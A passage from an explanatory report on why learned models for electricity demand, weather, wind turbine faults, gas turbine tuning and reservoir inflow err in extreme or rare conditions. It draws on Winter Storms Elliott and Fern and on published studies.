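where $A_t$ is the demand on day $t$ and $f(x_t)$ is the model's forecast from that day's conditions. If no past day was colder than 15 °F, the sum has no term for a day at 0 °F. Two models that agree on every past day get the same total, however much they disagree about 0 °F, so nothing in the data favours either.

A single extreme day in the training records helps only a little. If a model's error is 1.5% on each of 1,095 ordinary days and 10% on one extreme day, the extreme day contributes about 4% of the total squared error. A change that halved the error on that day but raised the error on ordinary days from 1.50% to 1.53% would increase the total, so training to minimize that total would not favor the change.

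### How three kinds of model extrapolate

In an invented example, a utility's evening demand is 40,000 megawatts at 40 °F and rises by 300 megawatts for each degree colder. The coldest evening in the training data was 15 °F, with a demand of 47,500 megawatts. Below 15 °F, actual demand rises by 500 megawatts per degree because electric heaters switch on to help the heat pumps, so it reaches 55,000 megawatts at 0 °F. All the models in the table fit the training data well.

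| Model | Forecast at 0 °F | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 47,000 MW | 14.5% too low |
| Linear regression | 52,000 MW | 5.5% too low |
| Neural network A | 49,750 MW | 9.5% too low |
| Neural network B | 54,250 MW | 1.4% too low |

A decision tree can only return the average of a group of past evenings. The coldest group contains evenings a little above 15 °F that averaged 47,000 megawatts. Any colder evening falls into the same group, so the forecast is 47,000 megawatts at both 0 °F and −20 °F. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many trees. Each tree's output is constant below its lowest temperature cutoff, so the sum is also constant in extreme cold.

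Linear regression continues the slope it learned beyond the training data. This is usually safer than a flat line, but it misses any change in slope. Forecasters often add the square or cube of temperature so that the formula can follow the U-shaped demand curve, but such a formula can bend sharply just outside the data.

A neural network is harder to predict. If its units replace negative sums with zero, then each unit, as the temperature keeps falling, ends up either permanently off or growing in a straight line. Far enough out, the whole forecast is a straight line with the slope

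$$\frac{d\hat{y}}{dx}=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{active}}w_j a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the weight that unit $j$ gives to temperature and $w_j$ is the weight of that unit in the forecast. Only the few coldest evenings in the data influence this slope much, and so do the arbitrary numbers from which training started. Networks A and B could be the same design trained twice. Their slopes are 150 and 450 megawatts a degree, and a test on ordinary evenings would not separate them. Networks built from units that level off, instead of growing without limit, eventually go flat like trees.

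A combination of features can also be missing from the training data even when each feature appears there. The data may include twenty very cold days and thirty holidays but no very cold holiday. If a model simply adds the two effects, it raises the forecast for the cold and lowers it for the holiday. But the data don't show whether people use less power on a holiday when it is 5 °F outside.

### What a good average leaves out

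One very bad day barely changes a model's average error for the year, as in the earlier example of the cold evening. Measures that give large errors more weight are only slightly more sensitive to it. If the error is 8% on one day and 1.5% on the other 364, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) rises only from 1.50% to 1.56%.

Real records show a similar pattern. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, had an average peak forecast error of 1.87% in January 2026, according to Smith and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (2026). But its day-ahead forecast was 7.65% too high on 27 January and 5.41% too high on the 28th. If the monthly figure is a plain average of the daily errors, those two days account for more than a fifth of the month's total error, and the error on the other 29 days averaged about 1.5%.

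Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for both the Texas and the federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that average error, the usual measure, was "wholly inappropriate" for judging forecasts, because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She also pointed out that the industry has no standard for accuracy. Without one, a buyer can ask for the largest errors in each of the past ten years and the weather on those days.

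### Winter Storm Elliott

The cold of December 2022 was expected, but the speed of the temperature drop was more unusual. On 14 December the National Weather Service warned of a high risk of temperatures far below normal across most of the country east of the Rockies from the 22nd to the 25th. During the storm, named Elliott, the temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell from 49 °F to 7 °F. *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025), by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids, compares recent winter storms. In the region that includes much of PJM, the average 12-hour temperature drop was 37 °F during Elliott and no more than 20 °F in any of the other storms.

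FERC and NERC had already examined demand forecasts in their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). It covers eight grid operators in the eastern United States, each of which forecast peak demand for 23 and 24 December one, two, three and four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for the 23rd and 8.51% for the 24th, whereas many operators aim for about 3% or less. If the errors had been independent, many more forecasts should have been too high.

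PJM, the largest of the eight, describes its forecasting process in its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Three companies supply hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. Several models, trained on three years of history, each turn the weather into a demand forecast. Software combines these into a weighted average, and staff adjust the result for each model's known weaknesses. The forecast peak for 23 December was 126,968 megawatts, 6.6% below the actual peak of 136,010. For 24 December, the forecast was 121,723 megawatts, 7.2% below the actual 131,113. Both actual figures include the demand that customers cut at PJM's request.

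Adjustments by PJM staff improved the forecast for 23 December and probably worsened the one for the 24th. On the 22nd, staff raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 megawatts to about 127,000, which closed a fifth of the gap to actual demand. On the 23rd, before the cold arrived, demand was running below the forecast. Staff concluded that the holiday was holding it down and would do so again the next day, and the final forecast for the 24th was lower than the preliminary 124,000 megawatts. In earlier years PJM had tended to forecast too much demand on winter holidays, and it had changed its methods to correct for that. The correction was reasonable for those earlier holidays but moved the forecast in the wrong direction during Elliott.

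PJM's training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and contained no cold comparable to that of December 23, 2022. "The model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23," PJM told S&P Global. The data also contained no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016. Even the lowest demand on the night of December 24 was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

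The neighbouring operators gave similar explanations. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, forecast a peak of 100,033 megawatts for the 23rd, but the actual peak was 105,916. Its subcommittee called the error of about 5.5% "abnormally high". MISO searched its records and found no December day with temperatures close to those expected. SPP, on the central plains, had errors of 9%, which it attributed to a lack of data about extreme wind chill. It also suspected that its models had lowered the forecast to account for expected snow and ice, which never came.

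New England's operator, by contrast, forecast its Christmas Eve peak accurately. Its spokesman could not give a specific reason, but he noted that temperatures there were probably closer to normal, which gave the software more comparable days to draw on. That fits the extrapolation explanation. But he also said that New Englanders rely less on electricity for heating, so demand there would have been easier to forecast in any case. The operator's off-peak forecasts were less accurate because the Arctic air moved further east than expected.

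None of these accounts says whether the models were neural networks, decision trees or regressions, so Elliott can't show which kind is safest. It is still good evidence about extrapolation, because all of the models learned from historical data, which is enough for the problem to arise.

### Separating the weather forecast from the demand model

A demand forecast can be wrong because the weather forecast was wrong or because the demand model responded wrongly to the weather. To separate the two, engineers rerun the model afterwards with the temperatures that actually occurred, which they call a backcast:

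$$A-f(w_F)=\bigl[A-f(w_A)\bigr]+\bigl[f(w_A)-f(w_F)\bigr]$$

Here $w_F$ is the forecast weather and $w_A$ the actual weather. The first bracket is the demand model's share of the error and the second is the weather forecast's. Suppose the original forecast was 127,000 megawatts, the backcast 130,000 and the actual demand 136,000. The weather forecast then accounts for 3,000 megawatts of the error and the model for 6,000.

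FERC and NERC found that operators who ran backcasts for Winter Storm Elliott still had large errors after correcting the temperature, so the weather forecast explained only part of the error. They did not publish how much of the error came from the weather forecast and how much from other sources. Such a breakdown would also need careful interpretation, because some models may predict the same load at any temperature below 15 °F. If the forecast was 10 °F and the actual temperature was 0 °F, a backcast with such a model would attribute none of the error to the weather forecast.

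Heating explains much of what the models could have missed. A heat pump moves heat from outdoors to indoors, and it becomes less efficient as the outdoor air gets colder. In severe cold an electric resistance heater, which works like a toaster, has to make up the difference. The electrical power a house needs is roughly

$$P=\frac{U\,(T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}})}{C(T_{\text{out}})}$$

where $U$ measures how fast the house loses heat and $C$ is the heat delivered per unit of electricity. With 68 °F indoors, the temperature difference is 36 degrees when it is 32 °F outside and 78 degrees at −10 °F, an increase of 2.2 times. If $C$ also falls from 2.5 to 1.35 because the backup heater is running, the power rises fourfold. That matches the upper end of the range FERC and NERC give for such homes. Extending a straight line from milder days would miss much of it.

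A rapid drop in temperature adds to the problem. Heaters normally switch on and off at different times, so only some are running at any moment. When the temperature falls 40 degrees in a few hours, nearly all of them run continuously. PJM checked whether a shift to electric heating explained its low forecasts and found no significant shift in its area. The low forecasts could still be due to existing heaters behaving differently in cold that the models had no data on.

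### Power plant failures mattered more

The forecast errors were large, but the power plant failures were much larger. At the worst point of the storm, 90,500 megawatts of generation in the eastern United States were unexpectedly out of service. Operators in the Southeast disconnected more than 5,400 megawatts of customer demand in total, the largest deliberate disconnection in the history of the eastern grid.

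PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 megawatts of available capacity. Even if it had known that demand would reach 136,000, it would have expected 22,000 to spare. But between the early morning and the evening peak, outages rose from 13,449 to 33,040 megawatts. By the next morning about 47,000 megawatts were unavailable, five times the error in that day's demand forecast. PJM had less than an hour's notice, or none, of 92% of the failures. It had to call on customers to cut their use and on generators to exceed their normal limits, though it never disconnected anyone.

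A better demand forecast might have given PJM a few more options. About 3,000 megawatts of slow-starting plants were idle because it was too late to start them, and another 1,692 megawatts were under maintenance that PJM needed 72 hours' notice to call off. But PJM might not have used those options even with a perfect forecast, because it would still have expected a surplus of 22,000 megawatts.

The estimate of plant failures had the same weakness as the demand forecast. PJM's staff expected cold weather to disable perhaps 5% to 10% of generation, based on recent history, and in the previous two winters the rate had peaked just below 8%. During Elliott it reached 24%. The closest precedent was the 2014 polar vortex, when 22% failed, but that was too long ago to be part of the recent history the staff used.

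### Winter Storm Fern, when forecasts were too high

In late January 2026, by contrast, PJM's forecast was too high. On 22 January PJM forecast a record peak of about 147,000 megawatts for the morning of the 27th. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, reported that hourly demand stayed below 140,000 megawatts throughout the storm.

Most of this error seems to have come from the weather forecast. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) compares the forecast with the previous record, set a year earlier. PJM had added about 2,000 megawatts for growth in demand and another 2,000 because it expected the day to feel 2 °F colder. The day felt 6 °F warmer than forecast. The demand forecast was too high by at least 7,000 megawatts, and at PJM's rate of about 1,000 megawatts per degree, the error in the weather forecast accounts for roughly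 6,000 of them.

Closed schools and offices probably explain some of the rest. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., just before the morning peak. Even if PJM had a list of closures in time, it would have no reliable way to estimate how many megawatts they add to or subtract from demand. PJM also noted that closures have become more common as more people can work from home.

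Overestimating demand was expensive. Many gas plants had to buy fuel for the whole weekend in advance, so PJM decided by the morning of the 23rd which plants would run until the 27th. Over ten days, it paid $805 million to plants that did not cover their costs from market income or that lost income by following its instructions. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the demand forecast, because PJM also scheduled plants early for fear that they would not start in the cold or would run out of gas. Those precautions probably helped. Romero Luna credited PJM's caution since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 megawatts at the peak of that storm to about 1,600 at the peak of Fern. Plants still failed in large numbers, and FERC reported that outages during Fern and a later storm were similar in size to those of January 2025.

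ERCOT also forecast too much demand. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), published two days after the storm, mainly attributes this to cloud cover, which kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected, and to school and business closures across the state. A later review by ERCOT (2026) added that large customers had cut their use, including an estimated 4,200 megawatts in oil and gas operations and 4,100 in cryptocurrency mining. Smaller cuts by steelmakers, data centres and others bring the total to almost 9,000 megawatts.

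ERCOT had forecast a peak of about 84,500 megawatts, assuming that nobody would cut back. It then added the estimated cuts to actual demand and got an adjusted peak of 84,558 megawatts. The clouds and closures also lowered demand, but ERCOT did not add their effects back, so a forecast that was right about everything else should have been higher than the adjusted peak. The close match means that either some errors cancelled out or the estimated cuts are too large. ERCOT was still analysing the difference when it published these figures.

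Like the disconnections during Winter Storm Uri, these cuts make the metered demand misleading as training data. If miners and factories kept running in the next storm, a model trained on that data could underestimate demand by thousands of megawatts. ERCOT would have to train on the adjusted figure or model large customers separately.

Forecasting models can make large errors when people change their routines. During the lockdowns of 2020, for example, offices and factories closed on days that the models treated as normal working days. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, substantially reduced these errors by continually adjusting their models to recent demand and by using data from Italy, which locked down earlier. These methods suit changes that last for months, but a cold snap may end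 before the model has adapted to it.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Forecasts of demand, wind and solar power all start from a weather forecast, and machine learning now produces some of those weather forecasts too. Conventional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the next few hours, then repeat that step to forecast further ahead. They need far less computing power and are often more accurate on average. The European weather centre ECMWF put one into regular service in February 2025, and the US agency NOAA did so that December.

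In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can extrapolate to stronger storms than it was trained on. They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately, but it was about as accurate as the others on global weather, so comparing average accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

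The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean region from the training data. That version had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts of real record-breaking heat, cold and wind from three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with those from ECMWF's leading physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the hot and cold records were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The three AI models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better.

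This kind of error is especially troublesome for grid operators in winter because errors in the weather and demand models can add up. A weather model that makes record cold too mild lowers the demand forecast, and a demand model that stops raising its forecast as temperatures keep falling lowers it again. Neither error would be visible on ordinary days. However, the weather forecasts for PJM's area were too cold during Fern, so operators can't assume that every error will be in the same direction.

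### What reduces these errors

The simplest remedy is to add a margin to the forecast by hand. In FERC and NERC's comparison, two operators that did so, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and LG&E/KU in Kentucky, had the lowest average errors for 24 December. This evidence comes from only two companies in one storm, and both still had to disconnect customers during it. During Fern, the same margin would have made the forecasts worse.

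Giving extreme days more weight in training addresses the imbalance described at the start of this section. In that example, counting the one extreme day 100 times would make it the largest single influence on the model. The cost is that the model then depends heavily on whatever else was peculiar about that day. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

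Giving one extreme day a weight of 100 and each of the other 1,095 days a weight of 1 reduces the effective sample size from 1,096 days to about 129. This weighting is impossible if the data contain no extreme day.

Finding more examples is usually better. PJM's three-year window left out the polar vortex of 2014. Forecasters can include records that old, but they have to correct them for changes in heating, rooftop solar and industry since then. The hurricane experiment suggests that examples from other regions can help too. For instance, an operator in Tennessee could train a model on very cold days in Ohio if the model also has data on how people in each place heat their homes.

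Physical knowledge can fill some of the gaps in past data. A utility could calculate heating demand from a formula like the one above and train a model to predict only the remaining difference. If that model uses decision trees, its correction will level off in extreme cold, but the calculated heating demand will keep rising. The formula still needs accurate figures for insulation and backup heaters. The best measured evidence for including physics comes from weather forecasting, where the physics-based model predicted record-breaking weather better than the AI models did, despite their strong average performance.

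Combining forecasts is the most common remedy, and it works only if their errors differ. If $n$ forecasts have typical errors of the same size $\sigma$, no overall bias and a correlation $\rho$ between any two, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging seven models reduces the error by 44% when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 2% when it is 0.95. Models trained on the same three years of data may make different errors on ordinary days, which averaging partly cancels, but similar errors in a storm unlike any in those years. PJM was already averaging several models and three weather forecasts before Winter Storm Elliott, and its demand forecasts were still thousands of megawatts too low. Weighting the models by recent accuracy doesn't solve this, because the best model in a mild November may not be the best in a deep freeze.

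Forecasts made by different methods should have less correlated errors. In *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA (2025) reported that combining its AI and physics-based forecasts consistently beat either alone in initial tests. NOAA also reported that its new AI model predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the model's predecessor but their intensity worse. An operator considering the combination would want to see its errors on days of record cold separately, because its forecasts could be better overall but worse on those days.

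## Learned models of turbines and reservoirs

A model of a single gearbox, combustion chamber or river often has very few past failures to learn from. It also lacks the averaging that helps a regional demand forecast, where many of the small errors cancel out across millions of customers.

### Spotting a failing wind turbine

To recognise failures directly, a model would need many examples of them, and a wind farm may see only a few gearbox failures in a decade. Engineers therefore usually train a *normal behaviour model*, which learns only how a healthy turbine runs. The data come from the turbine's control system, which stores temperatures, speeds and power every ten minutes. For a gearbox bearing, the model might predict the temperature from the wind speed, the power output and the outdoor temperature. Software then tracks the difference between the measured temperature $T_t$ and the prediction:

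$$r_t=T_t-\hat{T}(x_t)$$

If a turbine bearing stays several degrees hotter than predicted, friction may be increasing. In a thesis on turbine drivetrains, Chesterman (2025) uses the pattern of abnormal temperatures to identify which kind of failure is developing.

This depends on training data from healthy equipment. Suppose a good bearing runs at 60 °C at full power and the software raises an alarm at 6 °C above the predicted temperature. If the bearing was already worn for half of the training year and ran at 68 °C during that time, the model learns an average of 64 °C. The alarm threshold is then 70 °C instead of 66 °C, so the worn bearing does not trigger it. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes the difficulty of isolating truly normal data as "widely acknowledged but rarely resolved".

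*CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents public data from 36 turbines at three wind farms, covering 44 periods that led up to a fault and 51 periods of normal operation. At two of the farms, the operator had replaced every missing value with zero. These farms also often logged a turbine's status only when it changed, so one lost message could leave a stopped turbine marked as running. The team had to add a check for turbines that produced almost nothing in good wind.

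The third farm's logbook recorded only when each fault began. The team excluded the 14 days before each fault from the normal data, but damage can show much earlier. In *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures*, Gigoni, Betti and colleagues (2019) found anomalies up to two months before a turbine stopped. With a fault like that, excluding 14 days would leave about six weeks of damage in the normal data.

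### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 turbines, of which 10 (1%) are about to fail. Its detector catches 90% of failing turbines and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. It finds 9 of the 10 failing turbines, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 15\%$$

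For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

A test set with many faults can hide this problem. In the data from Gück and colleagues, 44 of the 95 periods (46%) contain a developing fault, which is useful for comparing methods. On that data, about 94% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A wind farm operator who expected 94% and got 15% might conclude that the detector had broken, when only the share of faulty turbines had changed.

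Inspecting after every alarm can be worthwhile even if only 15% of alarms are real. If an inspection costs €2,000 and catching a failing gearbox early saves €150,000, then 59 inspections cost €118,000 and the 9 real finds save €1.35 million. The balance is less favorable offshore, where each visit needs a boat and calm weather. The savings also depend on technicians still looking carefully after several wasted trips.

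The unit used for the false-alarm rate also matters. A turbine produces 52,560 ten-minute readings a year, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about 53 false flags per turbine each year. Gück and colleagues therefore count an alarm only after at least 12 hours' worth of abnormal readings, but the detector can then miss a fault that develops faster.

The best method, an autoencoder, had an overall score of 0.66, where random guessing gets 0.5. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the sensor readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them, and a poor reconstruction is treated as a sign of trouble. It rarely mistook healthy operation for a fault, but it flagged relatively few of the abnormal readings. A simpler method, an isolation forest, found many anomalies but mistook healthy operation for a fault so often that it did no better than guessing. The team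 chose the 12-hour rule because it suited all 95 periods, including the ones used for scoring, so 0.66 may be slightly too high.

Gück and colleagues published these results as scores, without counts of missed faults and false alarms, so a wind farm can't use them in the calculation above. They also complain that many publications highlight a couple of successful detections. Gigoni and colleagues ran a larger test than most, covering 150 turbines in Italy and Romania. It used two years of past data, followed by a year of live operation in which the system detected "several anomalies". This is encouraging evidence that early warning is possible, but an operator would also need to know how many alarms were false.

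Misses and false alarms are easier to count when researchers introduce the faults themselves. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) used a wind-farm benchmark with nine introduced faults to test a detector designed mainly to avoid false alarms. The false-alarm rate was about 0.08%, but the detector missed three faults, all of them cases where a sensor read 5% or 10% too high. The study concludes that these misses limit the detector's use on its own where safety is at stake.

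Nine faults are too few to measure a detection rate well, and field data often contain just as few. One of the three farms in the public dataset had only six faults. A detector with a true detection rate of 61% would have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

### When the maintenance log is vague

Engineers check whether an alarm was right by comparing it with the maintenance log. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, examined 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines at 31 wind farms, covering about nine years. The code for the affected system was missing from 1,251 records. Technicians had filed the replacement of worn brake pads under "Hydraulic Systems". The old codes also had no separate category for pitch systems, which adjust the angle of the blades, so work on them was filed under rotor blades or central hydraulics.

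Such entries can make a good detector look bad. If it warns of a pitch fault and the technician files the repair under hydraulics, the comparison will show a false alarm and a missed fault. Many inspections, routine servicing jobs and software resets were also labelled corrective in the log, and an engineer who treated each of these records as a failure would train or test the detector on failures that never happened.

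Malyi and colleagues used a large language model to correct the records from the technicians' notes. It changed the maintenance type of 24.5% of them. It could not establish a failure mode for 21%, usually because the notes did not make clear what work had been done. Malyi checked a sample of 800 records and approved 77.5% of the failure-mode results. These labels are much better than an empty field, but engineers would still have to read the notes before using them to judge a detector, because almost a quarter of the results were rejected. The approval rate may also be somewhat high, since Malyi helped develop the system.

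### Tuning a gas turbine's flame

A person decides how to respond to a wind turbine alarm, but some gas turbines already have learned models that adjust combustion in a closed loop.

Most of the difficulty comes from pollution limits. A hot flame produces more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. Older turbines cooled the flame with water or steam. *Tuning Approaches for DLN Combustor Performance and Reliability* (2005), from the industry research institute EPRI, describes the dry low-NOx (DLN) combustor, which replaced this method and keeps the flame cooler by mixing the fuel with extra air before burning it. But a flame with too little fuel can go out, and near that point it burns less completely and produces more carbon monoxide. Under some settings the flame pulses, and the resulting pressure oscillations can damage the combustor.

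A tuning engineer tries to avoid all of these problems by adjusting the turbine's settings, mainly the flame temperature and the fuel split, which is the share of fuel that goes to each group of nozzles. Settings that work in October may fail in January, because colder air is denser and the composition of the gas supply varies, so plants often bring in a tuning engineer every season.

GE Vernova, a turbine manufacturer, sells software that continuously adjusts turbines derived from jet engines. According to Saker's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency*, the software first records how the turbine behaves under varying conditions, then uses these data to build a neural network that predicts the turbine's behaviour. Once the network has passed quality checks, the software uses it to send adjustments every two seconds. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes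 the company's competing product, which adjusts the fuel distribution and outlet temperature with a controller that learned from recorded data by reinforcement learning. A separate physical calculation estimates the temperature at the turbine inlet.

Physics sets the limits on flame loss and pressure oscillation, and the plant's permit usually sets the emission limit, so the model can't relax any of them. According to GE Vernova's *Reduce Acoustics, Emissions, and Fuel Spend with Automated Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Tuning*, a webinar in which Saker also spoke, the tuning software doesn't connect directly to the turbine. It sends adjustments to the plant's existing control system, which still enforces its own safety limits. This is a sensible design, because even a badly wrong network can't apply a dangerous setting directly.

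Saker concluded in the webinar that the software therefore cannot harm the equipment, but the design does not support so strong a claim. A control system can only enforce limits that somebody programmed, using quantities that its sensors measure. Months of oscillation just below the limit could still wear out parts. A faulty sensor can also give the model and the control system the same wrong reading. Suppose the NOx limit is 15 parts per million and the analyser reads 10% too low. If the model holds the reading at 14.5, actual emissions are about 16.1, and a control system that relies on the same analyser will not detect the excess.

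Having a person check each new network before it takes control would help, but GE Vernova's two accounts differ on human oversight. The article calls model building "human-supervised". In the webinar, Saker said the software updates its models "without any human intervention", although GE Vernova does some remote monitoring, especially at the start. A buyer should find out which is right, because a network that retrains itself on data from a drifting sensor will learn the drift.

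Someone must also rank the goals the model is tuned to meet. *Operational Flexibility & Performance Services*, from TTS Energy Services, another seller of automatic tuning, gives the example of a plant whose exhaust catalyst removes NOx. If oscillations have damaged the combustor before, the plant's operators may accept more NOx from the flame to reduce them. A network tuned to put low NOx first could work as designed and still shorten the machine's life.

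### How well learned tuning works

The published performance figures come from the sellers. Saker reports fuel savings of 0.5% to 1%, and reductions of up to 14% in carbon monoxide and up to 12% in NOx. Siemens Energy reports a NOx reduction of about 10%. No independent test of either product seems to be public.

GE Vernova's most direct evidence is a trial at one customer's plant, where engineers switched the software off and on again. Emissions were much lower with it on, but the plant was also running at a different load. Saker said this was because emissions had previously restricted the plant's output. Load also affects emissions, so the trial doesn't isolate the software's effect.

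The trial also compared the software with a fixed schedule from manual tuning. GE Vernova sells another automatic tuning system that, instead of machine learning, uses engineers' combustion models and live measurements of pressure oscillation. A trial comparing the software with that system would show how much of the benefit comes from the neural network and how much from adjusting the turbine more often.

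EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005) provides some independent evidence on how long plants keep such software. It surveyed optimisation software in US power plants, most of it on coal-fired boilers. Of the 280 to 300 coal boilers that had used the software since the early 1990s, only 100 to 130 were still running it, all in a closed loop. Closed-loop optimisation of combustion is therefore decades old, and some plants found it worth keeping, but more than half of the installations had gone out of use. These numbers alone don't show whether the software failed, the boilers closed or nobody maintained the models. They are also too old to be a good guide to today's gas turbines.

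### Forecasting the water that reaches a reservoir

Hydropower companies need to know how much water will flow into a reservoir over the next hours and days. Conventional models calculate this by simulating how water moves through simplified stores of snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Many newer models use a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), a neural network that processes weather data one time step at a time and carries memory values forward. The memory is useful because snow that falls in January might not reach the reservoir until May.

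For each memory unit, the network calculates

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the stored value and $g_t$ is the new information, which lies between −1 and 1. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the latest weather and its own previous state. They set how much of the old value stays, how much new information enters and how much of the result passes on. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so $h_t$ always lies in that range too. A final layer adds up the units to give the forecast flow:

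$$\hat{y}_t=b+\sum_j w_j h_{j,t}\;<\;b+\sum_j|w_j|$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the forecast, and anyone with the trained network can calculate it before a flood occurs. With a constant $b$ of 2 and three weights of 30, −20 and 10, the forecast can never exceed 62, whatever the rainfall.

### Floods above the ceiling

Hydrologists worried that learned models would fail in extreme floods. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) tested this on US rivers by removing the largest floods from the training data. On the most extreme events, the learned model, an LSTM, beat one of two conventional models and was only slightly worse than the other. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) ran the same test on a hybrid that combines an LSTM with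 a conventional model. The hybrid did slightly better than the LSTM alone in the largest floods.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, objected that nobody would deliberately leave known floods out of a working model. They trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments with every flood included, then replaced the rain on certain days with that of a storm expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They measured flow in millimetres a day, the depth the water leaving a catchment each day would have if spread evenly over it. For a catchment of 1,000 square kilometres, one millimetre is a million cubic metres of water.

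The network's predictions had a ceiling of 73 millimetres a day, even though it had trained 20 times on a flood of 183 millimetres a day. The table shows the results of enlarging the network or adding US rivers to the data.

| Model | Training data | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest forecast in storm tests | Highest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 units | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
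| LSTM, 256 units | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| LSTM, 64 units | Swiss and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| LSTM, 256 units | Swiss and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid | Swiss | None | 144 | 183 |

The forecasts stayed well below the ceiling because reaching it would require every unit to be at its limit at once. Even 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days did not push the smallest LSTM above 60. The team found that in one-day storms the input gates kept much of the information about the extra rain out of the memory, so it never reached the final layer.

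As a result, the LSTM responded less and less to heavier rain. In the three catchments with the most runoff, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the forecast flow rose by only 6%. Hydrologists would normally expect the flow to rise at least in proportion to the rain, because saturated ground absorbs less. Penalising the largest errors more heavily in training raised the ceiling to 110, but the highest forecast only rose from 60 to 63.

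The LSTM was the best of the models on ordinary accuracy. Its median across the catchments was 0.84 on a standard score where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid and 0.50 for an established Swiss model. It also had smaller errors than the hybrid on actual peaks in the test years. A company that chose by these scores would pick the LSTM, even though it was the least able of the models to forecast a record flood.

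In the hybrid, the LSTM does not forecast the flow directly. Each day it sets the parameters of 16 copies of a conventional model, which then do the water accounting. Roughly speaking, each store in that model releases a fixed fraction of its contents:

$$Q=kS$$

The LSTM can limit $k$, but not the amount of stored water $S$, so the forecast keeps rising with the rain. In the three catchments above, it rose by 51%. That doesn't prove the hybrid right, because the storms were artificial, the team changed the rain but not the other weather, and no measured flood exists to compare with the forecasts. Real floods may also rise faster than a fixed fraction allows. According to Baste and colleagues, the 2022 tests had already indicated that making a network conserve water is not enough by itself.

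Newer work suggests the problem persists. *HydroTuring* (2026) applies physical tests to river models, including a released LSTM from the family behind a 2024 study of global flood forecasting. When the testers raised the rain to up to ten times the largest storm, adding 526 millimetres in total, the forecast runoff rose by only 35 millimetres. They had to fill in some of the model's inputs with data for an average catchment, so the result does not measure the full forecasting system. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), language models drew on past cases to help run a conventional flood model, and all five language models tested underestimated the largest flood on record. The study suggests adding an LSTM, which could introduce its own upper limit on predicted flows.

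Even large datasets leave doubt about how well models forecast the worst floods, because such floods are rare everywhere. *Hapi* (2026), which introduces a new learned model for the United States, compares forecasts of 200-year and 500-year floods. Assuming that the river would stay as it was worked best one day ahead. The new model was best two and three days ahead, though in one case by only 0.001. Typical locations had no more than two such floods in the test period, so a few more could easily change these rankings. The researchers also had to estimate what counts as a 500-year flood from 44 years of records.

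### From a low forecast to the dam's gates

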